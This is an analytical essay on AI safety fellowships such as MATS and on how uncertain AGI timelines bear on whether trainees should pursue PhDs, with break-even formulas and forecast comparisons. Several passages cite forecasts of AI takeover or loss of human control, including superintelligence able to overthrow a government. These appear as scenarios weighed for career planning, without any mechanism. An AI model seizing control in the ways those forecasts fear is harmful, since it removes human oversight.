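MATS chose its summer fellows in three stages. First, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short. Next, applicants for empirical research received a score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on soft skills. MATS reduced the research part for people from other fields, counting experience only distantly related to the projects they wanted at 60% of its normal value. Finally, the top 600 or so applied to particular mentors, who ranked them.

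The website compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers the whole application, and MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers a standard coding test. In the table, the admission column gives the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher test score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A test no better than chance would give 0.5.

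| MATS cohort | Variation in mentors' ratings explained by the application | Coding test and admission | Correlation of coding test with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 8% | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| Eighth | 34% | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| Ninth | 26% | 0.78 | 0.02 |

According to the website, applications explain at most about 25% of the variation. Two of its three results are higher than that, though the three average 23%. These figures are probably too high, because each cohort had fewer than 70 fellows with complete data, and a model with several inputs will explain some of the variation in such a small group by chance. The 8% for the seventh cohort is roughly what chance alone would produce.

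The coding test helped predict who got into MATS, but not how well they did there. The author concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight. This goes a little too far, because mentors rated only the people who were admitted. Most of them could presumably code well enough for their projects, and those with low scores must have impressed MATS in some other way. The test could still be useful for rejecting people who would have struggled, even if it doesn't help rank those who got in.

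Mentors' ratings also have problems. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but a fellow who does well on one usually does well on all of them. A single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in their scores. None of the four scores directly measures whether a fellow can choose good questions. MATS tests applicants' research taste during selection, and it could learn a lot by giving fellows a similar test when they leave.

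Judgments made over a longer period aren't much more stable. Thomas-Walters cites data from LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, in which a senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. The two who turned out best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If experienced people find it this hard to tell who is promising, many applicants who narrowly miss a place are probably about as good as the fellows who narrowly get one.

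### What would the fellows have done otherwise?

None of these results compare alumni with those near misses, and nobody has published the share of near misses who work in AI safety. Suppose 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety. If 75% of the people MATS almost admitted do too, the program has little effect on whether people enter the field, but if only 30% do, it has a very large effect.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety, checked 17 talent programs, including MATS, Astra, LASR, SPAR and Anthropic's. At least $70 million has gone into programs like these. None of the 17 had published results for any comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Those that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' guesses.

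Some evidence suggests that many fellows would have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have found another way in. That seems right, but without a mentor, some of them might have spent a year working alone on a bad idea first.

Without the fellowship, an alumnus's job might have gone to someone equally good. In that case, the fellowship changed who does the work but didn't add a researcher to the field. To find out, someone would have to ask employers who else they could have hired, and none of the 17 programs has published anything on this.

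Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in the comments that the program mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and doesn't need to be the only reason they get hired. This is a fair point, and it matters more if the deadline is close. Getting someone into useful work a year sooner adds a great deal if only three years are left. But measuring how much time a fellowship saves also requires a comparison group. The 10% of alumni who thought MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months were guessing how long it would have taken without the program.

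Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of the field, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The funder may therefore know more than anyone can learn from public sources.

Thomas-Walters proposes using existing records to compare applicants just above and just below a program's cutoff. The program would look up how many in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Since the two groups were nearly equal when they applied, a large difference would probably be due to the fellowship. Most of the information is on LinkedIn, but programs would need a legal basis, such as the applicants' consent, to use it this way.

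This would be hard at MATS because there is no single cutoff. The score determines who reaches the last stage, but almost nobody near the bottom of that group gets a place, and each mentor then ranks applicants separately. It would probably be best to compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first ones on the waitlist. One round is also too small, since a study with 60 people in each group could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 80% against 57%. MATS would have to combine several rounds, or several programs would have to combine their data.

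Some people on the waitlist will have gone to another fellowship, so the study would compare MATS with the next best program. That is useful to someone choosing between them, but less so to someone deciding whether to do a fellowship at all. The study would also measure the effect only on people who barely got in. The strongest fellows might gain less, because they had other options, or more, because they can make better use of a good mentor.

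A commenter suggested that MATS could instead choose fellows at random from its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away, so even slightly worse fellows could do real harm. His objection doesn't apply to looking up what happened to people who applied years ago.

An 18-month follow-up in either study would be too short to show who becomes a research lead. Someone would have to follow the same people for at least five years and record who supervises others, who sets a team's direction, and whose ideas other researchers take up. The summer 2023 cohort will reach five years in 2028. If MATS still has the applications from its first four programs, most of the work would be finding out what roughly 150 alumni and a similar number of rejected applicants are doing now.

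## How much does a long training cost when the deadline is uncertain?

A researcher who spends five years in training loses little if the deadline is decades away, but loses nearly all chance to contribute if it is two years away. In March 2023, Alex Lawsen, then an advisor at 80,000 Hours, tried to work out how much someone loses by training when they don't know the deadline. Lawsen's post, *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, and the comments under it contain most of the considerations that still matter.

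Lawsen started from forecasts on the site Metaculus of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The median was July 2027. The forecasters gave a 41% chance to AGI arriving after January 2029, then about six years away, and a 9% chance to dates that had already passed. Lawsen dropped the 9% and divided 41 by the remaining 91, which gives 45%. If work done after AGI is worth nothing, someone who delayed her career by six years would keep about 45% of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if training multiplied the value of her later work by more than 91/41, or about 2.2, which is the break-even multiplier.

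The 45% is the chance that she finishes before AGI arrives. She keeps 45% of her career's value only if, having finished in time, she can expect as many more years of useful work as she could at the start. On the Metaculus forecast she could expect more, because it had a long tail, with an 11% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive before 2050. If we interpolate between the points that Lawsen quotes and count all work until 2050, she keeps 55% to 60% of her expected working years, and the break-even multiplier falls to about 1.75.

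### A formula for the break-even multiplier

The calculation also assigns no value to work done during training, which Lawsen thought was badly wrong for PhDs. A better formula would give partial credit for students' research.

Suppose there is a constant yearly chance *r* that the deadline arrives, training takes *T* years, and a year of work during training is worth a share *p* of a normal year. The chance that the deadline still hasn't come after *t* years is e^(−rt). Someone who starts work now can expect 1/r years of work before the deadline, each worth 1. Someone who trains can expect (1 − e^(−rT))/r years during training, each worth *p*, and e^(−rT)/r years afterwards, each worth *m*. The two choices are equally good when

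m = e^(rT) − p(e^(rT) − 1)

If *p* is 0, *m* is 1 divided by the chance of finishing in time, as in Lawsen's calculation. If *p* is 1, training involves no loss and *m* is 1.

With a constant yearly chance *r*, the median deadline is about 0.69/*r* years away. The table gives the multiplier for a five-year PhD. The *p* = 0.35 column fits a student who spends a year and a half on courses and then does safety research at half a full-time researcher's value, and the *p* = 0 column fits one whose dissertation is unrelated to safety.

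| Median deadline | Chance it comes within five years | *m* at *p* = 0.5 | *m* at *p* = 0.35 | *m* at *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 16% | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 10 years | 29% | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 5 years | 50% | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 3 years | 69% | 2.09 | 2.41 | 3.17 |
| 2 years | 82% | 3.33 | 4.03 | 5.66 |

The multiplier hardly changes while the deadline is far away. At *p* = 0.5, moving the median deadline from 25 years away to 20 raises the multiplier from 1.07 to 1.09, while moving it from three years away to two raises the multiplier from 2.09 to 3.33.

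This helps with a disagreement in the comments. Tristan Cook objected that Lawsen had shown only that people shouldn't plan around a single date and that personal fit matters, not that the decision depends little on timelines. Cook thought shorter timelines should raise the bar for personal fit in choosing a PhD. Lawsen replied that timelines don't change the value of the options very much, while fit changes the value of a PhD a great deal. Lawsen seems right for people whose median is 15 or 20 years, and Cook for people whose median is under five. The bar is *m* in both cases, so a student who would gain enormously from a PhD may clear it even with a short median, while one who would learn little won't clear it even with a long one.

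The degree's length matters in the same way, because *m* depends only on *p* and the ratio of training time to the median deadline. At *p* = 0.5, a one-year fellowship with a two-year median has the same multiplier, 1.21, as a five-year PhD with a ten-year median. With a three-year median, a three-year PhD has to make later work 1.5 times as valuable, and a seven-year PhD about three times as valuable. A student who already has a master's degree and expects a close deadline therefore has a good reason to prefer a short European program.

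Nobody has measured how much a PhD multiplies the value of a safety researcher's work, so a student can use the formula only to calculate how large that multiplier would have to be to justify a PhD.

### Why the median is not enough

Few people believe the chance is the same every year. Suppose a student thinks there is a 70% chance that the deadline is exactly two years away and a 30% chance that it is 15 years away. Her median is two years, so the table suggests a PhD would have to make her work 3.33 times as valuable.

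If she starts work now, she can expect 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 15 = 5.9 years of work. If she does a five-year PhD at *p* = 0.5 instead, she does the equivalent of one year of work if the deadline comes in two years. If it comes in 15, she does the equivalent of 2.5 years during the PhD and then ten years worth *m* each. Her expected total with the PhD is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (2.5 + 10*m*), or 1.45 + 3*m*, which equals 5.9 when *m* is about 1.48.

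So she could be right to enroll even if she thinks there is a 70% chance that enrolling will turn out to be a late pivot. She would lose one year's worth of work to the late pivot, whereas if the deadline is late, the PhD improves ten years of her work.

A student who feels sure of the date needs a larger multiplier. If she is certain the deadline is ten years away, *m* is 1.5 instead of 1.21, because there is no chance of a long career after the PhD. If she is certain it is four years away, no multiplier is large enough.

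Lawsen argued that AGI forecasts are unreliable, so people should spread their probability over a wider range of dates than the forecasters do. Lawsen acknowledged that this also puts more weight on very early dates. But the late dates usually matter more here, because they can add decades of useful work, while an early date can take away only a few years.

### Is a year of work worth more now than later?

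The analysis so far counts a year of safety research in 2040 as much as one in 2027. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, objected to this assumption in a comment on March 31, 2023. He agreed that fit matters and that a PhD is partly useful research, but thought Lawsen had understated the case for urgency quite a bit.

One of Todd's reasons was the growth of the AI safety community, which Todd estimated at 40% or more a year. If timelines were short, Todd estimated, the community would still be growing by 10% to 20% or more a year when the danger arrived. Someone who helps to build it a year earlier therefore achieves roughly 10% to 20% more. Todd concluded that a year of labor now is worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years.

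This range is a little high for the growth rates Todd gives. Over ten years, 10% annual growth compounds to a factor of 2.6, and 20% to 6.2. A factor of ten requires growth of about 26% a year. Growth that began at 40% and fell steadily to 10% would produce a factor of about nine, so the top of the range is plausible only if it includes the fast early growth.

Todd's other reason, that some work has to happen in sequence, applies directly to research because researchers sometimes need the result of one experiment to design the next. A hundred people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as ten people working for ten years. Todd didn't estimate the size of this effect, which must vary a lot between problems. Many people can test models for dangerous abilities in parallel, but a new theory of how networks learn may need several rounds of ideas, each building on the last.

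If work loses value at a yearly rate *d*, *r* + *d* replaces *r* in the formula. With *d* = 0.15 and a five-year PhD at *p* = 0.5, the multiplier for a ten-year median rises from 1.21 to 2.0, nearly what a three-year median gives without a discount. For a two-year median, it rises from 3.33 to about 6.5. The student who gave a 70% chance to a deadline in two years and 30% to one in 15 would need a multiplier of 2.54 instead of 1.48, because most of the gains from her PhD come late.

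Lawsen replied the next day that this was a useful consideration, but that the original calculation had left out many other things, several of which favored training:

- Work done after AGI probably isn't worth zero, especially on the definitions that Metaculus uses.
- A PhD mostly replaces the most junior years of a career. It doesn't push the same career back by five years.
- People working just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it will look like.
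- Research leads may become more valuable as the field grows, if most newcomers are junior and need direction.

Someone who skips the PhD also spends her first years learning the basics, so those years are worth less than a normal one. If they are worth 0.75 of a normal year and PhD years are worth 0.5, a PhD student gives up only a quarter of a normal year's value for each year of training. Without a discount, the required multiplier then falls from 3.33 to 2.16 for a two-year median, and from 1.21 to 1.10 for a ten-year median. But *m* now compares the PhD graduate with someone who has learned a lot in five years of work, so a given multiplier is harder to reach.

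As the field grows, adding another junior researcher becomes less valuable, but adding someone who can supervise junior researchers could become more valuable. If so, a student who expects to become a lead should use a low discount rate or none, and one who expects to run other people's experiments should use a higher one.

Todd agreed that there are reasons work could become more valuable closer to the deadline, and said the original comment should have mentioned them. Neither person tried to estimate the net effect. A 15% discount seems reasonable for community building and rather high for a future lead, though this is a guess.

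Lawsen also raised the possibility of changing course, but wasn't sure which choice it favors. It is easier to quit a PhD than to start one. But someone who finds out that timelines were short because AGI has arrived is too late to switch, while someone who finds out that they are long still has time.

### What forecasters expect now

Someone who read Lawsen's post and started a five-year PhD in autumn 2023 would finish in 2028. Several prominent forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers before then.

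The shortest of these forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

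Their biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In the runs of their own model that match the 1.7-fold speedup, the median arrival date is February 2027. Several of these methods use data about the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

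The group's forecasts have also moved quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. At that time, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speedup they inferred in November. The group aims to publish an update every quarter, so a student who enrolls in 2027 could read about twenty more before she graduates.

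Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He forecast three to five years in June, then shortened that to two to three years in October, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026).

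DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can do everything that human minds can, including inventing new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, which would be about 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028.

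In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In the same discussion, Erdil and Kokotajlo traced most of their disagreement to whether AI can speed up its own development without more computers. In a "software-only singularity", AI systems find better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and the improved systems find further improvements, until ten years of progress takes perhaps six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance within three years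 because he doesn't think the evidence is good enough to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

Recent experience gives some reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), the public and AI experts had all underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18. If Hassabis's two to three years stretched by the same proportion, AGI would arrive in two to nine years. This range extrapolates a long way from short-range predictions, and Todd didn't test whether a software-only singularity is possible.

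The table treats each date as the median deadline and assumes a constant yearly chance of the deadline arriving. The figures are for someone starting a five-year PhD now, with *p* = 0.5 and no discount.

| Forecaster | Event | Expected date | *m* if this were the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | More than 10 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 2.1 to 3.3 |
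| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | About 2.1 |
| Shane Legg | Full AGI | About 2031 to 2034 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | About 1.15 |

### Are these dates deadlines?

None of these events is by definition the deadline for safety research. The deadline could come because AI does the research so well that people have nothing to add, or because people lose control of AI and can no longer use what they learn.

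Minimal AGI probably wouldn't set a deadline by replacing researchers. Most people can't choose a good research question or supervise a team, so an AI that matches most people may not be able to either. Full AGI is much closer to such a deadline, since it would have the abilities of the best researchers. Even so, Hassabis hopes to work out the next level of physics with an AGI and some great human scientists, which suggests he expects people to contribute for at least a while.

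The Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to classify because its definition compares AI working alone with people working without AI. A company could prefer the AI on that comparison and still get better results from the two together. If the only concern were AI replacing human researchers, human safety work might remain useful for some time after 2027.

Lifland and colleagues are more worried about control. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. If they are right, the most important safety work has to happen before the system exists, so the deadline could be 2027 or earlier.

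Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. If that were the deadline and the chance stayed the same every year, a five-year PhD would need a multiplier of 4.3. Christiano doesn't think any single current approach is more likely than not to let people control such a system, and the hope is that AI will work out the solution during the period of very rapid progress. People who can check that solution would then be extremely valuable for a short time, and a second-year PhD student might not be ready.

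The deadline may also be later than expected. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, even though recursive self-improvement should be taken seriously. He expects jobs to change radically and people to adapt. This is a good argument against treating an AGI date as the end of human work in general, but it is weaker for safety research, because a few companies do much of that research and could adopt new tools within weeks.

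Erdil's 2040 date for full automation, by contrast, may well be later than the deadline for safety research, even if the forecast is right. If full automation includes physical work, AI could take over research done entirely on computers years earlier.

### Combining the forecasts

A student can split her probability between forecasts. Suppose she puts some on the AI Futures Project's forecast, with a median deadline one year away, and the rest on Erdil's, with a median about 13.5 years away. The table gives the multiplier for a five-year PhD at *p* = 0.5 for different probabilities on the shorter forecast.

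| Weight on the short forecast | *m* without a discount | *m* with a 15% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.15 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2.18 |
| 90% | 1.55 | 4.46 |
| 100% | 16.5 | 34.4 |

Without a discount, going from complete trust in Erdil to 90% trust in the AI Futures Project raises the multiplier only from 1.15 to 1.55, so the PhD looks hopeless only if she is nearly certain that the deadline is close. The increase is small because the AI Futures Project's forecast gives her an expected 1.4 years of work, while Erdil's gives her more than 19. Even with a 10% weight, Erdil's forecast supplies 60% of the working years she can expect.

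With a discount, the short forecast matters much more. At 90%, she would need the PhD to make her work about four and a half times as valuable. For a student who takes both forecasts seriously, how quickly safety work loses value may therefore matter as much as which forecast is right. Both columns also assume that a year of work achieves the same amount whether the deadline is close or far away. If it achieves more when little time is left, she should give the short forecast more weight than its probability alone would justify.

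## Which timeline should trainees and funders plan for?

A student who plans only for the most likely date may still be planning for an improbable one. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord divided one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts into American presidential terms. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for some later time. The next term was the most likely, but by this forecast anyone who planned only for it had a 65% chance of being wrong.

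She also has to consider leverage, or how much her work would achieve if a particular timeline turned out to be right. Suppose she thinks an early deadline has a 60% chance and a late one 40%, but with time to train she would achieve four times as much before the late one. Preparing for the late deadline then has an expected value of 1.6 (0.4 × 4), against 0.6 (0.6 × 1) for the early one, even though the early one is more likely.

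### Kidd's procedure

In 2023, Ryan Kidd of MATS noticed that many newcomers became convinced AGI was close and dropped everything to work on projects that would pay off only if it was. Many of them lacked the experience to contribute much that soon. Kidd's *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* suggests an exercise. The student writes down the probability she assigns to AGI arriving in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042. For each date, she writes the plan she would follow if she were certain of it and estimates how much that plan would lower the risk of catastrophe. She then multiplies each estimate by the probability of its date and works toward the plan with the largest result, which mathematicians call the "argmax".

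One commenter, who expected AGI within five years, asked what was special about those dates. Kidd said that people could choose others. Anyone doing the exercise now would have to choose different ones, since 2027 is weeks away.

The table tests the procedure on three plans, with invented numbers for what each would achieve.

| Plan | Early date (50%) | Middle date (30%) | Late date (20%) | Kidd's score | Total over all dates |
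|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fellowship, then a job testing current models | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B: fellowship, then a PhD on AI safety | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| C: PhD on mathematical theory | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Kidd's procedure picks A because it scores each plan only at the date the student wrote it for. B has the higher total because it is fairly useful at every date. If she keeps her credences in the middle and late dates in the same proportion, the procedure picks A once her credence in the early date passes 43%, but A doesn't have the highest total until about 62%, so between those figures the procedure picks the wrong plan.

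Kidd allowed for mixtures of plans (the "~" in the title), but recommended them to people who are risk-averse about their impact. In this example, B is better even for someone who cares only about the average result. So she should probably fill in the whole table, which takes six more estimates than Kidd asks for.

The result may still be very close. A commenter imagined someone who would have eight times as much impact in a long timeline but thought a short one seven times as likely. Planning for the long timeline has slightly higher expected impact, but this person would spend years working toward a future they didn't expect, and the commenter thought the strain could outweigh that small advantage. Kidd also warned people not to adjust their credences to justify the plan they already prefer.

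### Getting the estimates right

Several commenters thought aspiring researchers underestimate what they could do soon. One had seen a few people make useful contributions within their first year, though most of them already had a background in machine learning. Another had often heard people say they were choosing a PhD because they would have basically no impact if timelines were short. This commenter thought such people were overlooking governance and outreach, where they might be useful sooner. If either commenter is right, the numbers in the early column should be higher.

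The second commenter also pointed out that forecasts had kept getting shorter, and advised people to allow for further shortening. That is reasonable, but a student can only make this adjustment once. If she expects her forecast to be shorter next year, she should shorten it now, and then she has no reason to expect a change in either direction. Not every forecast has shortened, either. Ord notes that between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later while Ege Erdil's moved earlier.

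Perhaps the most useful comment was that a plan should produce evidence. Plans that treat a date as certain will tend to ignore new information about timelines. A student learns a lot from a few months of research, such as whether she enjoys it and whether a mentor thinks her ideas are any good. Plan B gives her this information before she commits to a PhD, and if she finds she would rather run experiments than choose them, she can take plan A's job instead.

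It is harder to say how long she should keep exploring. A commenter whose median timeline was 15 years applied a mathematical rule that people should spend roughly the first 37% of their time looking at options before they commit, which allowed five or six years. But only about three years were left if earlier software engineering counted as exploring, and less than one if a computer science degree counted too. The rule also assumes that people can't go back to an option they have passed over, but in careers they often can.

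### The older argument about timing

This debate began when AI seemed much further away. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work to reduce threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The main reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness. Someone who works on a threat long before it arrives may choose the wrong problem or approach, or do something that better tools will later make easy.

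Ord gave four reasons to start some work early. A movement's direction is easier to change while the movement is small. A person who trains early has more years to use the training. Recruiting compounds, so an hour of it might produce a hundred hours of work later. And some research has to happen in a fixed order, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

At the time, a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among the leading researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that recruiting or setting direction was worth ten times as much. He recommended that people concentrate on direction, training and growth for the next decade, which has now passed, and on direct research after that.

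In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that uncertainty about when AI will arrive strengthens the case for direct work. If AI comes late, many people who haven't yet entered the field will have time to help. If it comes soon, only the people already there can. Extra work usually matters more when less will be done overall, so early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability suggests.

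Cotton-Barratt's model makes this precise. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work on it might add about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work is then worth half as much if twice as much work will be done in total. The model compares AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving in the five decades after that ("later"), using three ratios. The values are median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

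- how likely soon is compared with later: 0.22
- how relevant today's work is to soon compared with later: 1.5
- how much work the problem will receive in total if AI comes later compared with soon: 10

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work aimed at the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though the late scenario was four to five times as likely.

This assumes that work done now doesn't lead to more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that adding 1% to all the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher forever. Work on the late scenario is then about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models, and took them as weak support for more work on early scenarios.

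The researchers' estimates differed so widely that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each ratio and 153 with the highest. The contrast between the models is more useful to a trainee than these figures. The second model fits a future research lead better because she will train and direct others, which is another reason for leads to give late deadlines more weight than engineers do.

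One reader of Ord's essay objected to the idea that people achieve more by joining a field while it is small. The reader argued that early researchers solve the easiest problems and leave harder ones for those who come later, so the two effects should cancel out. This is a good objection if later researchers have time to arrive, but if the deadline comes first, nobody else would have solved the easy problems.

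In 2015, Cotton-Barratt counted anything up to 2035 as "soon", which many people would now call a medium or even long timeline. The scenarios people compare today are much closer together, so the third ratio should be smaller than ten. If the total work done on AI safety grows by 10% to 25% a year, it will be about two to five times as large in 2036 as in 2029. On the first model, a 2029 deadline should then get two to five times the weight its probability alone would give it.

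### What Forethought adds

In Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill add that preventing AI from taking over is worth more if the future that follows is better, a consideration these models leave out. They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and ask how good the future would be in each if AI doesn't take over.

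They assume that nearly all the value lies in getting close to the best possible future, and that this requires four things to go right. Each row of the table is conditional on the rows above it, and the last row is their product.

| Taylor and MacAskill's estimates | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
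| No other global catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and cooperate | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Taylor rates the future with automation in 2035 as 29% better than the one with automation in 2027, and MacAskill rates it 54% better. To do as much good as cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, a researcher would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Both rate 2045 below 2035, largely because they expect authoritarian governments, particularly China's, to have more influence by then.

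Two people whose estimates of how good the 2027 future would be differ about fivefold still agree that 2035 is better, which is somewhat reassuring. But most of 2035's lead comes from the rows on values and reflection, where the authors admit to guessing. They write that a slightly different model, or doing the exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 ahead. They consider the general point more important than the numbers.

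Forethought suggests different timelines for different people. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work now should probably lean toward short timelines, because if timelines are short, there would be too little time to train anyone else. Funders should lean toward 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. With more time, they could build organizations and perhaps pay for large amounts of AI labor. People who mainly want to improve a future without an AI takeover should lean toward 2045, since a takeover is less likely if there is longer to prepare.

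### Which group does a trainee belong to?

A trainee doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two groups. She plans to do direct work but can't do much of it yet, and like a funder, she has resources that take time to produce results.

If she finishes the Anthropic fellowship in May 2027, she will have seven months to work before the end of that year, or about eight and a half years before the end of 2035. If her contribution grows in proportion to the time she works, each month would have to achieve roughly 20 times as much in the short timeline for leverage alone to justify planning for it, so the end of 2027 is too close for a new trainee. For someone who can start today, the figure is still high, at about 12, so the advice to experienced people is probably right only if a month of work is far more valuable when time is short.

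But planning for 2035 doesn't by itself justify a PhD. A typical American PhD that starts in autumn 2027 would leave her about two and a half years before the end of 2035. If her research during the PhD is worth half as much as the work she would otherwise do, her later work would have to be about 2.1 times as valuable for the PhD to break even. With a three-year European PhD, it would have to be about 1.3 times as valuable. A long PhD looks better if she gives substantial weight to dates well after 2035.

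Delaney similarly argues in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that staff at leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all assign the same probabilities. For the AI safety community as a whole, Delaney tentatively suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, this date is about half as far away as the median, so someone with a ten-year median would plan for about five years.

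Some of Delaney's considerations favor planning for different timelines depending on how dangerous AI is. If the risk is low, most of it probably comes from unusually short timelines, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should focus on those. If the risk is very high, short timelines may be nearly hopeless, and people may achieve more by preparing for longer ones in which they have a chance. Two students who agree about timelines but disagree about the risk could therefore have good reasons to choose different training routes.

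### Should the field decide how many people take each route?

In the comments on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, Benjamin Todd suggested that if short, medium and long timelines are equally likely, it might be best for something like 70% of people to work on short timelines and 15% on each of the others. He reasoned that the community can have more impact if timelines are short. Some people would still build skills for the long term, but fewer than usual.

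Todd didn't say how he got these figures, but Cotton-Barratt's assumption about doublings can produce them. If success in each scenario is equally valuable, it's best to divide the total work of present and future researchers among the scenarios by probability, with a third for each. Future researchers will arrive too late for the short scenario, so present ones have to do its entire share. If future researchers do 1.1 times as much work as present ones, the total is 2.1 times the present researchers' work, and a third of that is 70% of their work.

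The answer depends heavily on how many people join later. If nobody does, only a third of present researchers should work on the short scenario, but all present researchers should if newcomers will do twice as much work as they do. The model also assumes that newcomers can do anything present researchers can. This is least true of work that requires long training, because someone who enters in 2031 can't finish a PhD by 2033. So even a field that puts most of its effort into short timelines has a reason to start some people on long training now.

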